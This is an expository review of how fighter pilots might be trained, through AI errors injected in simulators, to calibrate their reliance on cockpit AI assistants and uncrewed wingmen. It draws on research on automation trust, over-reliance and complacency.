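# Training Fighter Pilots for Calibrated Reliance by Exposing Them to AI Failures in Simulation

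## AI assistants in the fighter cockpit and what calibrated reliance means

Fighter pilots have begun to fly with software that identifies targets, raises alerts and recommends actions, and a few now direct uncrewed aircraft from their own cockpits. The software makes mistakes, and pilots will act on them if they accept everything it produces, but they lose its benefits if they ignore it entirely. Calibrated reliance means relying on the AI where it is likely to be right and checking or overriding it where it is not. One proposal for teaching this is error injection, in which instructors make a simulated AI assistant fail at chosen moments so that pilots first meet its errors in a simulator rather than in combat.

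In a hypothetical engagement, a pilot has an unidentified aircraft on radar, far beyond visual range, and the AI assistant labels it hostile. The pilot has a few seconds to accept the label, check it or reject it. Accepting it means treating the aircraft as an enemy and perhaps firing on it. Checking it means comparing it with something independent, such as the underlying sensor readings or a wingman's radar picture, while the distance closes. Rejecting it means continuing to treat the aircraft as unidentified. Hesitating over a correct label may give the other aircraft the first shot, while accepting a wrong one may lead the pilot to shoot down a friendly aircraft or an airliner.

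Lockheed Martin (2026) flight-tested an AI model at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada that put its own combat identification on an F-35 pilot's display. The company describes this as a first for a tactical AI model in flight. The model identifies ambiguous emitters. *Lockheed test-flies F-35 with artificial intelligence to quickly ID unknown contacts* (Breaking Defense, 2026) explains that "emitters" usually refers to sources of radio-frequency signals, such as radars and communications systems. An unfamiliar signal can come from a new threat or from a well-known radar that has switched modes. F-35 pilots already depend on software to turn sensor readings into icons, because the aircraft is meant to fight at ranges where pilots can't see their opponents. Most of the seemingly independent evidence a pilot might check has therefore also passed through software.

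Lockheed Martin's release does not include the model's error rate or how often the pilot agreed with it. It does report that after the flight, engineers labelled new emitters, retrained the model on them within minutes and loaded the update for the next flight. This matters for training because a pilot's sense of where the assistant goes wrong could be out of date one sortie later. Other manufacturers are also testing AI assistance but have disclosed even less. Dassault has flight-tested two AI functions for crew support on the Rafale but has not disclosed what they do, according to Satam (2026) in *Dassault Tests Rafale with New AI Technologies for Crew Support*.

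An uncrewed wingman is a semi-autonomous combat aircraft directed by a pilot in another aircraft. The US Air Force calls its version a Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), and an F-22 pilot controlled one in flight for the first time in early October 2026 (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). The uncrewed aircraft carries two kinds of software. Flight autonomy keeps it flying safely, and mission autonomy supplies the tactics that a pilot would otherwise bring to the fight, as Colonel Timothy Helfrich explained on the panel covered in AFA's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026). The pilot sends commands from a tablet over a data link and receives feedback on whether the aircraft is following them.

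The Air Force keeps flight autonomy and mission autonomy separate so that it can change the tactics without touching the safety-critical code. Helfrich reported that on one test flight the team switched from one company's mission autonomy to another's without landing. A failure of flight autonomy may take the aircraft out of its assigned airspace and endanger everyone nearby, while a failure of mission autonomy may send it towards the wrong target even though it is flying well. A pilot who has watched an autonomous wingman hold formation for an hour has therefore learned something about its flight autonomy but very little about its mission autonomy.

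### Trust and reliance

Trust is a pilot's belief that the AI will do its job, and researchers usually measure it with a rating. Reliance is what the pilot does, which may be accepting, checking or rejecting what the AI provides. Most researchers start from the definition in *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which describes trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Lee and See separate this attitude from behaviour because other factors also affect reliance. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to engage it. In the experiments they review, people with high self-confidence and low trust in the automation tended to take manual control, while people with low self-confidence and high trust tended to leave the automation running.

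A pilot could therefore finish training reporting less trust in the AI but still accept the same labels, perhaps because reading the raw signal in the time available seems even less likely to work. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people relied on the advice appropriately. Evidence that a training programme works needs to include which labels pilots accepted and rejected.

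Lee and See consider trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. In one of their examples of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene while a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In an example of distrust, some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

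Trust also needs two properties beyond matching the AI's average capability, which Lee and See call resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is high, a large drop in performance produces a large drop in trust. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A pilot with high specificity might accept the emitter model's label for a common radar, check its label for a rare one, and check nearly everything once an opponent starts jamming. A pilot with low specificity applies one opinion of "the AI" to all of these cases, and that opinion might be right on average but wrong on most of the occasions that matter.

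People can rely on automation too much, which Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called misuse, or too little, which they called disuse (the closest current terms are over-reliance and under-reliance). They also used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people left working with it. Pilot training can at best partly compensate for that problem.

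The terms complacency and automation bias describe how over-reliance comes about. Complacency is checking the AI less than the situation requires. Automation bias is letting automated advice outweigh or replace one's own examination of the evidence. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, automation bias has contributed to harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, as they do for the pilot of a single-seat fighter in combat.

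The experiments that Lee and See review fit that account. People whose only task was to watch the automation caught almost all of its failures. Those who also had other tasks did much worse when the automation was highly reliable. Researchers found the same result with highly experienced pilots, whom Lee and See do not identify as fighter pilots, and with infrequent faults. In one experiment, people's answers to a questionnaire about complacency were a poor guide to how well they would detect failures. People who scored high on complacency detected 53.4% of failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%.

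### Misses and wrong recommendations

A miss is a failure in which the AI gives no alert although there is a problem or threat. It can lead to an omission error, in which the pilot doesn't notice the problem either. This would happen if the assistant in the opening case showed nothing while an enemy fighter approached, and the pilot took the lack of an alert to mean there was no threat. A wrong recommendation is an incorrect diagnosis, identification or piece of advice. It can lead to a commission error, in which the pilot accepts it, for example by firing on an airliner that the assistant has labeled hostile.

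A wrong label at least gives the pilot something on the display to check, but a miss does not. To guard against misses, the pilot has to keep searching other sources on every flight, even when everything looks fine, though the assistant misses nothing on the great majority of flights.

Designers can usually reduce misses by lowering the alert threshold, but this produces more false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley identified false alarms as a common cause of disuse, often because whoever set the threshold had ignored how rare the danger was. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 of 1,000 radar tracks are hostile, and the assistant correctly labels 19 of those 20 but also labels 5% of the 980 harmless tracks hostile. It gets 95% of all tracks right, but only 19 of its 68 hostile labels, or 28%, are correct. A pilot who checks every hostile label from this system is behaving sensibly. Judging a pilot's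 reliance therefore requires knowing how often a given kind of output is right in the conditions at hand, not just the assistant's overall accuracy.

### Measuring reliance

For recommendations, two fractions do most of the work:

- Over-reliance = wrong recommendations accepted / all wrong recommendations
- Under-reliance = correct recommendations rejected / all correct recommendations

*From Text to Trust* (2025), a study of people making predictions with AI help, used nearly the same pair of fractions. Each has its own denominator, so over-reliance is visible even when the AI is usually right. Someone who accepts everything from an AI that is right 90% of the time will choose correctly 90% of the time but have an over-reliance score of 100%.

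In an invented example, an assistant makes 100 calls, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. A pilot works through these calls before training and a comparable set afterwards.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct calls accepted (of 90) | 88 | 80 |
| Correct calls rejected | 2 | 10 |
| Wrong calls accepted (of 10) | 7 | 2 |
| Over-reliance | 70% | 20% |
| Under-reliance | 2% | 11% |
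| Total errors | 9 | 12 |
| Cost, if accepting a wrong call costs 5 and rejecting a correct one costs 1 | 37 | 20 |

Over-reliance has fallen by 50 percentage points, but the pilot now makes 12 mistakes instead of 9. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If an over-reliance mistake is five times as harmful as an under-reliance mistake, total harm falls from 37 (7 × 5 + 2) to 20 (2 × 5 + 10). The break-even ratio is 1.6 to one, and below that the training has increased total harm.

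Whether the training helps also depends on how accurate the assistant is. If engineers improve it until it is right 99 times in 100, and pilots go on accepting and rejecting its calls at the same rates, the expected loss per 100 calls is about 5.7 for the untrained pilot and 12 for the trained one. With these rates and the five-to-one ratio, the trained pilot does worse than the untrained one once the assistant is right more than about 96.6% of the time. Real pilots would presumably adjust to a better assistant, at least partly, but how far and how fast is uncertain, especially when the software can change between flights.

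The five-to-one ratio is also a choice, and someone has to make it before judging whether a pilot has become too suspicious or not suspicious enough. Accepting a false hostile label may kill friendly forces, while rejecting a true one may result in the loss of the pilot's own aircraft, and the ratio will shift with the rules of engagement and with who else is in the sky. Less over-reliance does not always mean better calibration. A pilot who rejected all 100 calls would have an over-reliance rate of 0% but make 90 errors, for a weighted error total of 90.

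The tension between the two fractions appears in data from doctors. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) had doctors work through 30 cases each with a simulated AI assistant. For every case the doctor chose a diagnosis, saw the assistant's, made a final choice, learned the right answer and then rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. When trust was high, doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's misdiagnoses, against 8% when trust was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, against 40% otherwise. These percentages cover only cases where the doctor had at first disagreed with the assistant, and the comparison is correlational because trust varied on its own during the session. Still, an instructor who only lowers a pilot's trust should expect the pilot to reject more correct advice.

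Both fractions leave out misses, since a pilot cannot accept or reject an alert that never came. Researchers have to count separately how many of the missed threats the pilot found unaided. The fractions also leave out time, so a pilot who checks every label at leisure scores very well even though the delay could be fatal. And, as Raees and Papangelis point out, they do not show why a person agreed with the AI. Someone who gives the same wrong answer as the AI may have followed its advice or made the same mistake independently.

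Most of the experiments in their review deal with this by recording a person's own answer before showing the advice, but in a cockpit the assistant's label may well appear at the same time as the track. An instructor might solve this by having pilots fly matched scenarios with and without the assistant. A further limitation, which is harder to address, is that 20 of the 22 experiments used novices.

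### What the training is supposed to do

Lee and See's advice was to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust", and to train operators on how reliable the automation is, how it works and what it is for. They cite an experiment with a display that predicted other aircraft's movements. Pilots who knew the display was only partly reliable divided their attention better between the prediction and the raw data. In *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, an opinion piece in War on the Rocks, Christianson, Cooke and Herdt argue for teaching military operators both the limits of the AI and their own tendency to trust it too much. Two of the three are serving US officers with flying backgrounds, but the article relies on road-safety research for its claim that such awareness changes behaviour.

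After a long run of good performance from the assistant, a pilot comes to see checking as wasted effort, and a briefing does little to counter that experience. Error injection gives the pilot a contrary experience through a planned failure in the simulator, where it endangers no one. The debrief can then show which evidence would have exposed the error. Ideally, the pilot learns to check that evidence in similar conditions, which is what Lee and See mean by specificity. But the pilot may instead learn only that the assistant is unreliable, and start rejecting good labels along with bad ones.

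A serious objection to this training is that, according to Parasuraman and Manzey, automation bias occurs in experts as well as novices and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions", and simple practice does not overcome complacency. But training might still reduce the bias, and being caught out by a failure is a different experience from simple practice or a warning, so the proposal is still worth testing. The most direct tests are experiments in Berlin with students operating a simulated process plant, a very different task from flying a fighter. Studies of pilots are scarcer. The questions for both are whether encountering errors in the simulator changes what people do later, and whether it does so without causing too many needless checks and rejections of good advice.

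## How AI errors are injected in fighter simulators

An instructor running a simulator controls both the enemy and the software that reports on the enemy, so it is technically easy to make the AI wrong, but creating an error that a careful pilot could catch takes more planning. The closest thing to a step-by-step procedure comes from experiments that injected errors to measure trust, and only a few of them put military pilots in a fighter cockpit. Their methods for choosing an error, timing it and recording the response would transfer fairly directly to training. They are less useful for the debrief, because most of the experiments were not designed to teach participants to catch errors.

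### Choosing what fails

The instructor first chooses which AI function will fail. AI failures are easily confused with the equipment failures that simulators have staged for decades. For example, Stanford engineers and the US Air Force Test Pilot School have tested an AI copilot that runs on an iPad and searches checklists and manuals when something goes wrong. *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (Beach) reports that the team staged rare and cascading aircraft failures in a full-motion simulator. Twenty-four test pilots also flew a Learjet 25 through two scenarios, once with the assistant and once without it. The researchers are still analysing the results.

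In those tests, the emergency was a fault in the aircraft, and the team worked to keep the assistant's answers correct. To turn such a test into an error-injection session, an instructor would make the assistant bring up the checklist for the wrong fault and watch whether the pilot checked it against the instruments. A pilot who handles engine failures very well could still follow the wrong checklist.

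In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) simulated equipment failures and AI failures separately. Their 60 participants, aged 18 to 33 and recruited in and around Arizona State University, worked in pairs as the navigator and photographer of a simulated drone. They believed the drone's pilot was a computer program, but it was a researcher in another room following a script. In one equipment failure, the photographer's screen lost its flight data, and the pair could recover by getting the missing numbers from someone else's workstation. In one AI failure, the "synthetic" pilot flew towards an enemy waypoint while sending messages that it was on course. To recover, the pair had to stop believing the messages and report the problem through a separate channel.

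Having a hidden researcher introduce the AI's errors is also useful for training, because the researcher can follow a script and produce the same error at the same moment for every pilot.

The instructor then chooses the form of the error. In the hypothetical examples here, a pilot leads uncrewed wingmen against air-defence radars.

| Error | What the pilot sees | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
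| Miss | No alert when a hostile radar switches on | The raw warning display, or a report from another aircraft |
| Wrong identification | A decoy labelled as a missile radar | The individual sensor readings behind the label |
| Misleading confidence score | A score of 95% on a track where the sensors disagree | The same readings, or a run of wrong labels with high scores |
| Wingman misbehaviour | A wingman reports that it is on course but turns towards the wrong area | Its position on the map |

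Misleading confidence scores need special care because a single error doesn't prove a score wrong. An assistant that is 95% confident should still be mistaken one time in 20. Suppose it shows 95% on each of five tracks in a mission and its errors are independent. If the scores are accurate, two or more of the five labels will be wrong in only about 2% of missions. If the assistant is right only 60% of the time, two or more will be wrong in about 66% of missions. A pilot therefore needs to learn whether several labels were right before concluding that the scores are inflated, unless the instructor makes the underlying readings clearly contradict one of the scores.

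Wingman misbehaviour unfolds over time, so the pilot has to notice it while doing something else. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes an experiment with fighter pilots by Lyons and colleagues in which four of six scenarios included an erring wingman.

### Evidence, timing and workload

The instructor has to corrupt the assistant's output while leaving at least one other source intact, so that the pilot can detect the error. An undetectable error teaches the pilot only that the assistant is sometimes wrong. In the experiment closest to a fighter training session, reported in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025), participants saw a score that combined the sensor readings of four uncrewed wingmen. The experimenter could make the score misleading, and the participant could open each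 wingman's own readings to check it.

Opening the four wingmen's readings exposes a mistake in combining them, but it wouldn't expose a decoy that fools all four. To detect that, the pilot would need information from outside the formation. If the check takes 20 seconds and the pilot will be in missile range in 10, accepting the score unchecked may be the best available decision, and an instructor shouldn't call it complacency. Someone therefore has to time the check before the session, under the same workload the pilot will face.

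The timing of an error determines what the pilot expects when it occurs. Johnson and colleagues ran a 40-minute mission with no failures and then put two failures into each of the next four missions. They used trial runs to time the failures so that participants would meet every one and no two would overlap. Participants had between five and a half and ten minutes to overcome each failure, far longer than a fighter pilot would have for questioning a "hostile" label. However many errors a session includes, it also needs correct outputs in similar conditions. Without them, an instructor can measure over-reliance but can't tell whether the pilot is also rejecting good advice.

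Workload matters because people check more when they have little else to do. In an earlier experiment from Scielzo's company, reported in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023), 28 people searched a simulated city for tornado survivors with four or eight drones. Only five had worked as drone pilots or sensor operators. The software recommended flight paths, and every three minutes its recommendations switched between good and poor without announcement. A poor path might take a drone outside the search area or through smoke. Participants inspected 81% of the 841 sets of recommendations before deciding, which Hartzler and colleagues attribute to a fairly light workload.

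An error injected into a quiet moment mostly measures how well a pilot checks the AI when there is time to do so. Making the pilot busy enough to affect checking can be difficult. When Hartzler and colleagues doubled the number of drones in half of the missions, participants found fewer survivors but responded to the recommendations in much the same way.

### Recording the response and revealing the truth

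Hartzler and colleagues sorted responses into accepting without looking, rejecting without looking, and verifying first, which is more useful than just counting accepted recommendations. Of the 841 sets, participants accepted 23 and rejected 96 without looking, so when they skipped the check they usually leaned towards under-reliance. After checking, they accepted 71% of the good recommendations and 26% of the poor ones.

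That 26% matters for a debrief. A pilot who attacks a decoy without opening the sensor readings needs to learn when to check them, while one who opened and misread them needs practice in interpreting them. The instructor can tell which happened only if the simulator has logged what each pilot opened and when. Eye tracking would help with information that is always on the display, since pilots can read it without pressing a button.

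A short session gives coarse scores. If a mission has five tracks and two wrong labels, the pilot's over-reliance score can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. One mission may be enough to teach something, but judging an individual pilot takes several missions or results pooled across a training course.

Pilots may not notice the errors. When Hartzler and colleagues asked afterwards, only 15 of their 28 participants said they had noticed that the quality of the recommendations varied. Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, had a similar problem with 22 US Army drone operators. Half worked for an hour with a target-identification aid that was 90% accurate, and half with one that was 70% accurate. The errors were alerts for armoured vehicles that weren't there. The groups' scores did not differ significantly on either of two standard trust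 questionnaires.

The operators did notice some of the difference, since those with the better aid rated it as more consistent and were more willing to believe it over themselves when unsure. Because of the pandemic, the sample was also smaller than the planned 34, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, an instructor can't assume that a pilot has learned from errors just because the simulator produced them. The instructor can easily check by asking the pilot what seemed wrong before revealing the truth.

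The instructor can say whether the AI was right after each decision or wait until the mission is over. Immediate feedback lets the pilot adjust during the mission, but combat may not provide it. A pilot who dismisses a radar as a decoy might not learn whether it was real until after landing, if ever. Waiting keeps the mission more realistic and shows whether the pilot can find an error unaided. By then, however, the pilot may have forgotten what prompted a decision, so the instructor needs a recording of the display.

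In the debrief, instructor and pilot can replay the moment and look for the earliest evidence that should have raised doubt. They should also review some correct recommendations, including ones the pilot rejected or spent too long checking. Otherwise the session shows only cases in which suspicion was justified. This part of the procedure is inferred from the training's goals, and none of these experiments tested it with fighter pilots.

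### Four uncrewed wingmen in an F-16 simulator

Scielzo and Lin work for CAE USA, part of the simulator maker CAE, and the company funded their study. They recruited 14 military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience. The pilots averaged about 1,600 flight hours, not all of them in fighters, and their aircraft included the F-16, the F-35 and the Apache helicopter. The pilots' average age was 50, which suggests many had left front-line flying.

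Each participant sat in an F-16 training simulator with a tablet mounted in the cockpit and directed four simulated CCAs. Their task was to suppress enemy air defences by finding and destroying the radars that guide anti-aircraft missiles. Each of the four missions lasted up to 15 minutes and had five tracks, which could be real targets or decoys. The tablet showed a confidence score from 0 to 100% for each track. Under the rules of engagement, participants were to treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack. In two missions, some nearby fishing boats turned hostile, and participants had to steer around the area where the boats could detect them.

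Every participant flew all four missions, in one of four orders. The written description of the schedule is as follows.

| Mission | Hostile boats | First three recommendations | Last two recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Bad | Good |
| 2 | Yes | Good | Good |
| 3 | No | Good | Bad |
| 4 | No | Bad | Bad |

A table in the same paper gives different schedules from the text for two missions, with only bad recommendations in mission 3 and two good ones followed by three bad ones in mission 4. The text's version fits the results much better, because participants trusted the system about as much in mission 3 as in mission 2. The discrepancy is still a reason for caution about any finding that depends on the order of good and bad advice.

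After a participant destroyed a track or dismissed it as a decoy, the experimenter sent a damage or reconnaissance report to the tablet showing whether the decision had been right. Participants could rate their trust from 1 to 5 on the tablet whenever they liked, and the rating panel blinked after 45 seconds to prompt them. For much of the analysis, Scielzo and Lin gave more weight to ratings entered soon after a report.

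Mean trust was 3.82 in missions 2 and 3, where the advice was good or initially good, and 2.37 in missions 1 and 4. Participants also followed more of the recommendations and classified more tracks correctly in missions 2 and 3. The injected errors reduced correct classifications even though participants could check the scores and learned the truth after each decision. But under the rules of engagement, they were supposed to act on high scores, so some of those who attacked a decoy may have been following instructions rather than trusting the system too much.

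In a mission where every score was wrong, participants who worked this out from the first few reports could succeed by doing the opposite of what the scores suggested. Real assistants are rarely wrong so consistently. To have pilots practise verification, an instructor would need to mix good and bad scores so that neither following nor reversing them works for long.

Scielzo and Lin conclude that accuracy at the start of a mission anchored trust, and that later changes in accuracy did not significantly alter it. They may be right, but their missions don't separate the effect of a good start from the effect of more good advice overall. Mission 3 began well and had three good recommendations out of five, while mission 1 began badly and had two. Someone who adjusted their trust sensibly after every report would probably have given a higher average rating in mission 3 even without anchoring.

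The drone-search experiment offers a cleaner comparison because its missions had equal periods of good and poor advice and differed only in their order. Participants rejected more good recommendations in missions that began with poor advice, with a mean of 2.68 compared with 2.05 in missions that began with good advice. The first few minutes seem to have had some lasting influence on behaviour, but Hartzler and colleagues call this only a possible priming effect and found no significant overall difference in trust ratings between the four missions. If the effect is real, an instructor who injects an error in the opening minutes should expect more needless rejections later in the same mission.

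Scielzo and Lin also suggest that each new mission "reset" trust, with little carried over from the one before, possibly because the system was generally unpredictable. This interpretation would matter even more for training, because if trust also resets between a simulator session and the next real flight, a bad experience in the simulator might change very little. Scielzo and Lin did not test whether exposure to errors changed later reliance. Their study had no comparison group that trained without errors, and all four missions took place within a two-hour visit.

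The ratings participants entered during the missions had no significant relationship with how many recommendations they followed or how many tracks they classified correctly. Scores on a questionnaire given after each mission correlated with both, at 0.48 and 0.41 respectively. But those correlations combine missions with good and bad advice, and good advice should raise trust, compliance and accuracy together. They therefore don't show that trusting the system more made participants more likely to follow it. Scielzo and Lin do not report how often participants opened the individual wingmen's readings, which would have been the most direct evidence of verification.

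Scielzo and Lin compare pilots and novices only on general attitudes and comments. On a questionnaire about trust in technology, pilots averaged 3.96 out of 5 and novices 3.58. The novices were also about 17 years younger on average, so age could explain the gap as easily as flying experience. In comments after the study, pilots wrote more positive things about the CCAs, while the two groups expressed distrust about equally often. Scielzo and Lin report no comparison of how often pilots and novices accepted bad recommendations, so the experiment does not show that military experience made anyone less likely to accept them.

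### Measuring trust by gaze, takeovers and other work

Asking a pilot for a rating every 45 seconds is also distracting, so researchers have looked for signs of trust that don't require an answer. The most sustained effort was in Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that the US military research agency DARPA began in 2019 to develop trusted AI for dogfighting. In ACE, the AI manoeuvres the aircraft while the pilot manages the wider battle. A pilot who doesn't trust the AI should keep looking up from that work to see what the aircraft is doing.

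*Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022), a briefing by Colonel Dan Javorsek, who directed the US operational test team for the F-35, describes a way to measure a pilot's trust. The pilot is given a mission commander's task during a partly automated dogfight, and eye tracking from the helmet shows how the pilot divides attention between the task and the dogfight. DARPA (2023) reported that Air Force test pilots had flown L-29 jet trainers many times at the University of Iowa while cockpit sensors recorded their physiological responses. In January 2023, the Test Pilot School used simulators to study how well pilots and AI agents were aligned, ahead of planned flights in the X-62A, an experimental aircraft.

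Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, measured pilots' trust in autonomy in real aircraft. Nine pilots worked on a mission-management task while monitoring an autonomous agent that flew their aircraft in dogfight scenarios. The researchers recorded when pilots disengaged the autonomy, how much they cross-checked it and how hard they were working. After comparing these measures with conventional trust ratings, they concluded that the measures could indicate trust in real time. They had not yet worked out which readings meant that a pilot trusted the agent too much, too little or about right.

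The same pilot behaviour can be sensible or dangerous, so a researcher judging it has to know how well the autonomy was performing at that moment. A pilot who barely glances at the autonomy may be relying on it appropriately if it is flying well, but may be about to crash if it isn't. Similarly, a takeover may rescue the aircraft or give up a winning position.

*Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) presented a way to make the comparison, using a definition from Okamura and Yamada. The method requires three probabilities of success at a task: the autonomy's actual probability (P_auto), the pilot's probability when flying manually (P_man), and the pilot's estimate of the autonomy's probability (P_trust).

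- Over-trust: P_trust > P_man, and P_man > P_auto
- Under-trust: P_trust < P_man, and P_man < P_auto

Suppose a pilot would win 60% of fights from a certain position, the autonomy would win 40%, and the pilot thinks the autonomy would win 75%. This is overtrust, because the pilot will leave the autonomy in control when taking over would be better. If the autonomy would win 65%, the pilot's estimate is still too high, but leaving the autonomy in control is the right choice, so the formula does not classify this as overtrust. The formula is narrower than Lee and See's definition of overtrust because it includes only mistaken beliefs that lead to the wrong choice about who should fly.

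Taylor, from SoarTech, described a virtual-reality testbed called TrustMATE in which a pilot could take over from dogfighting autonomy at any time but also had other tasks to do. The researchers looked for signs of trust in takeovers, attention to the other tasks, and sensor data such as heart rate and gaze. They also tried to adjust trust during the fight through symbols in the pilot's head-mounted display. One showed the autonomy's assessment of the aircraft's position as offensive, neutral or defensive, and another showed the estimated chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. A third warned of coming manoeuvres so that a hard turn would not surprise the pilot.

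Pilots found the position symbol useful, and some wanted to see it only when the aircraft was on the defensive. The chance of winning was difficult to compute, and Taylor noted that the estimate would be useful only if it was reliable. The manoeuvre warning was not fully working when pilots evaluated it. The autonomy revised its assessments several times a second, so the developers had to slow the display to a rate people could follow.

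Error injection makes these measurements easier. In a live dogfight nobody knows the autonomy's chance of winning, but in a simulator the instructor can estimate it by running the same position many times and counting the wins. The instructor also knows exactly when an injected error begins, and so can score the pilot on how long they take from then to look at the relevant evidence and to take over. The instructor could use matched periods in which the autonomy flies correctly to measure how often the same pilot looks or takes over unnecessarily.

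Physiological signals are less promising for now. Scielzo and Lin put a sensor on participants' wrists, but they lost much of the data because the simulator's metal shell interfered with the wireless connection. They found a statistically significant but very small difference in the pilots' heart rates around the reports that revealed the truth. However, a change in heart rate after bad news does not necessarily reflect trust in the AI. Gaze has a direct connection with verification, though a pilot may look at a sensor reading without taking it in.

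Measurement can also support a pilot during flight. In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, which was partly funded through ACE, Smith and Schnell (2026) tested an attention-calibration system meant to help pilots divide their attention between monitoring the autonomy and their other tasks. Pilots worked on combat tasks during real aerial manoeuvres while the researchers simulated an autonomous agent in control of the aircraft. With the system running, overall task performance and trust rose and mental workload fell. Higher trust is an improvement only if the agent is reliable enough to justify it, so a fuller test of calibration would include moments when the agent flies badly. The study also compared flying with and without the system rather than testing it as training, and pilots who divide their attention well with its help may not do so without it.

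## What happens at an assistant's first failure

An assistant's first failure is the first error its user encounters after the assistant has worked correctly for some time. According to *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021), people tend to respond to it especially badly because they do not expect it at all. They may not notice the error. If they do, they may not understand it, because they haven't been following what the automation was doing. They may also have lost some of the skill they need to take over.

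A failure that an air force has seen many times can still be new to the pilot who meets it. In *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Wickens gives the example of a failure with a rate of 0.1% across all users that the typical user has never experienced. Suppose each of 20 pilots in a squadron has seen 500 labels from an assistant that gets one label in 1,000 wrong. Together they have probably met about ten errors, but about 60% of the pilots have met none.

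### How correct advice reduces checking

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe a feedback loop that develops while an aid keeps giving correct advice. Good advice raises the user's trust, and the user puts less effort into checking. If the next advice is also good, skipping the check has saved time without causing a problem, so the user checks even less. In a cockpit, the pilot would use the saved seconds to attend to the radar, the fuel or the wingmen. The pilot also gets no practice at recognising a wrong label, because there haven't been any.

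Checking less is partly sensible, since checking an assistant that is nearly always right rarely reveals an error. But a run of successes is weaker evidence of reliability than it may seem. An assistant that is right 90% of the time has about a 15% chance of getting 18 calls in a row right, and one that is right 95% of the time has about a 40% chance.

Steady performance also seems to make people less vigilant. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people did tracking and fuel-management tasks by hand in a flight simulation while automation monitored for system malfunctions. For some participants the automation caught a fixed share of the malfunctions, and for others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. People with the steady automation were substantially worse at noticing its failures.

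### One false diagnosis after 18 correct ones

In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system could develop nine faults, such as a leaking or blocked valve. When an alarm came on, the students had to identify the fault and order the right repair. They also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

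The students first spent up to four and a half hours learning the system and passed a test on the faults. On the second day, 14 of them worked without help, while three groups of 14 had an aid that diagnosed each fault. One group's aid gave only a diagnosis, another's also listed the actions to take, and the third's carried out the actions once the student confirmed. Students could check a diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow readings and history graphs, each of which appeared for ten seconds. The researchers told the students with aids to check the diagnoses, which would not always be right.

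The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly over two hours of work and then got one wrong. Six of the students who received only a diagnosis followed the wrong one, as did seven of those who also received a list of actions and five of those whose aid carried out the actions. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

When the aid first failed, 57% of the students using it got the fault right, compared with 93% of those without one. Over all 19 faults, however, the aided students got about 98% right, compared with about 91% for the unaided group. The one error also did the students little harm, because the warning light stayed red and they could try again, whereas a pilot who has fired on a wrongly labelled airliner can't undo the shot.

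Wickens argues that the more of a job automation does, the worse people cope when it fails. One experiment behind this claim used a simulated robotic arm. Participants practised for hours and completed six trials with correct guidance, but on the seventh trial the guidance led the arm towards a table. People whose autopilot followed the guidance did worse than people who steered along it themselves. If the same holds in combat, a pilot may be slower to catch a wingman that acts on a wrong identification than an assistant that only displays one. Manzey and colleagues found no such pattern in how many students followed the false diagnosis, although with groups of 14 they could easily have missed a moderate difference. Researchers have also argued over the general claim, as in *A Reply to Jamieson and Skraaning (2019)* (2020).

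### Looking without seeing

Mouse-click logs show that 11 of the 18 students who erred had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, but followed it anyway. The other seven had not, which suggests that they erred because they had stopped checking. Judged by what students opened, the feedback loop had done little harm. During the run of correct diagnoses, students with an aid had opened about 93.5% of the readings needed to verify each one, and had mostly cut back on readings that were useful but not essential.

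While the aid was right, students who would later accept the false diagnosis spent about as long on each reading as students who would reject it. When the false diagnosis came, those who rejected it slowed down, while those who accepted it kept their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues infer that many of those who accepted it still checked the readings but no longer paid attention to what they showed. They call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect and compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people miss something they are looking at.

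A pilot who looks at a sensor reading without seeing that it conflicts with the label never decides which to trust, because as far as the pilot knows, the two agree. This differs from knowingly discounting the reading, which involves noticing the conflict and judging the label more likely to be right. That judgment may be a good one, since sensors also fail.

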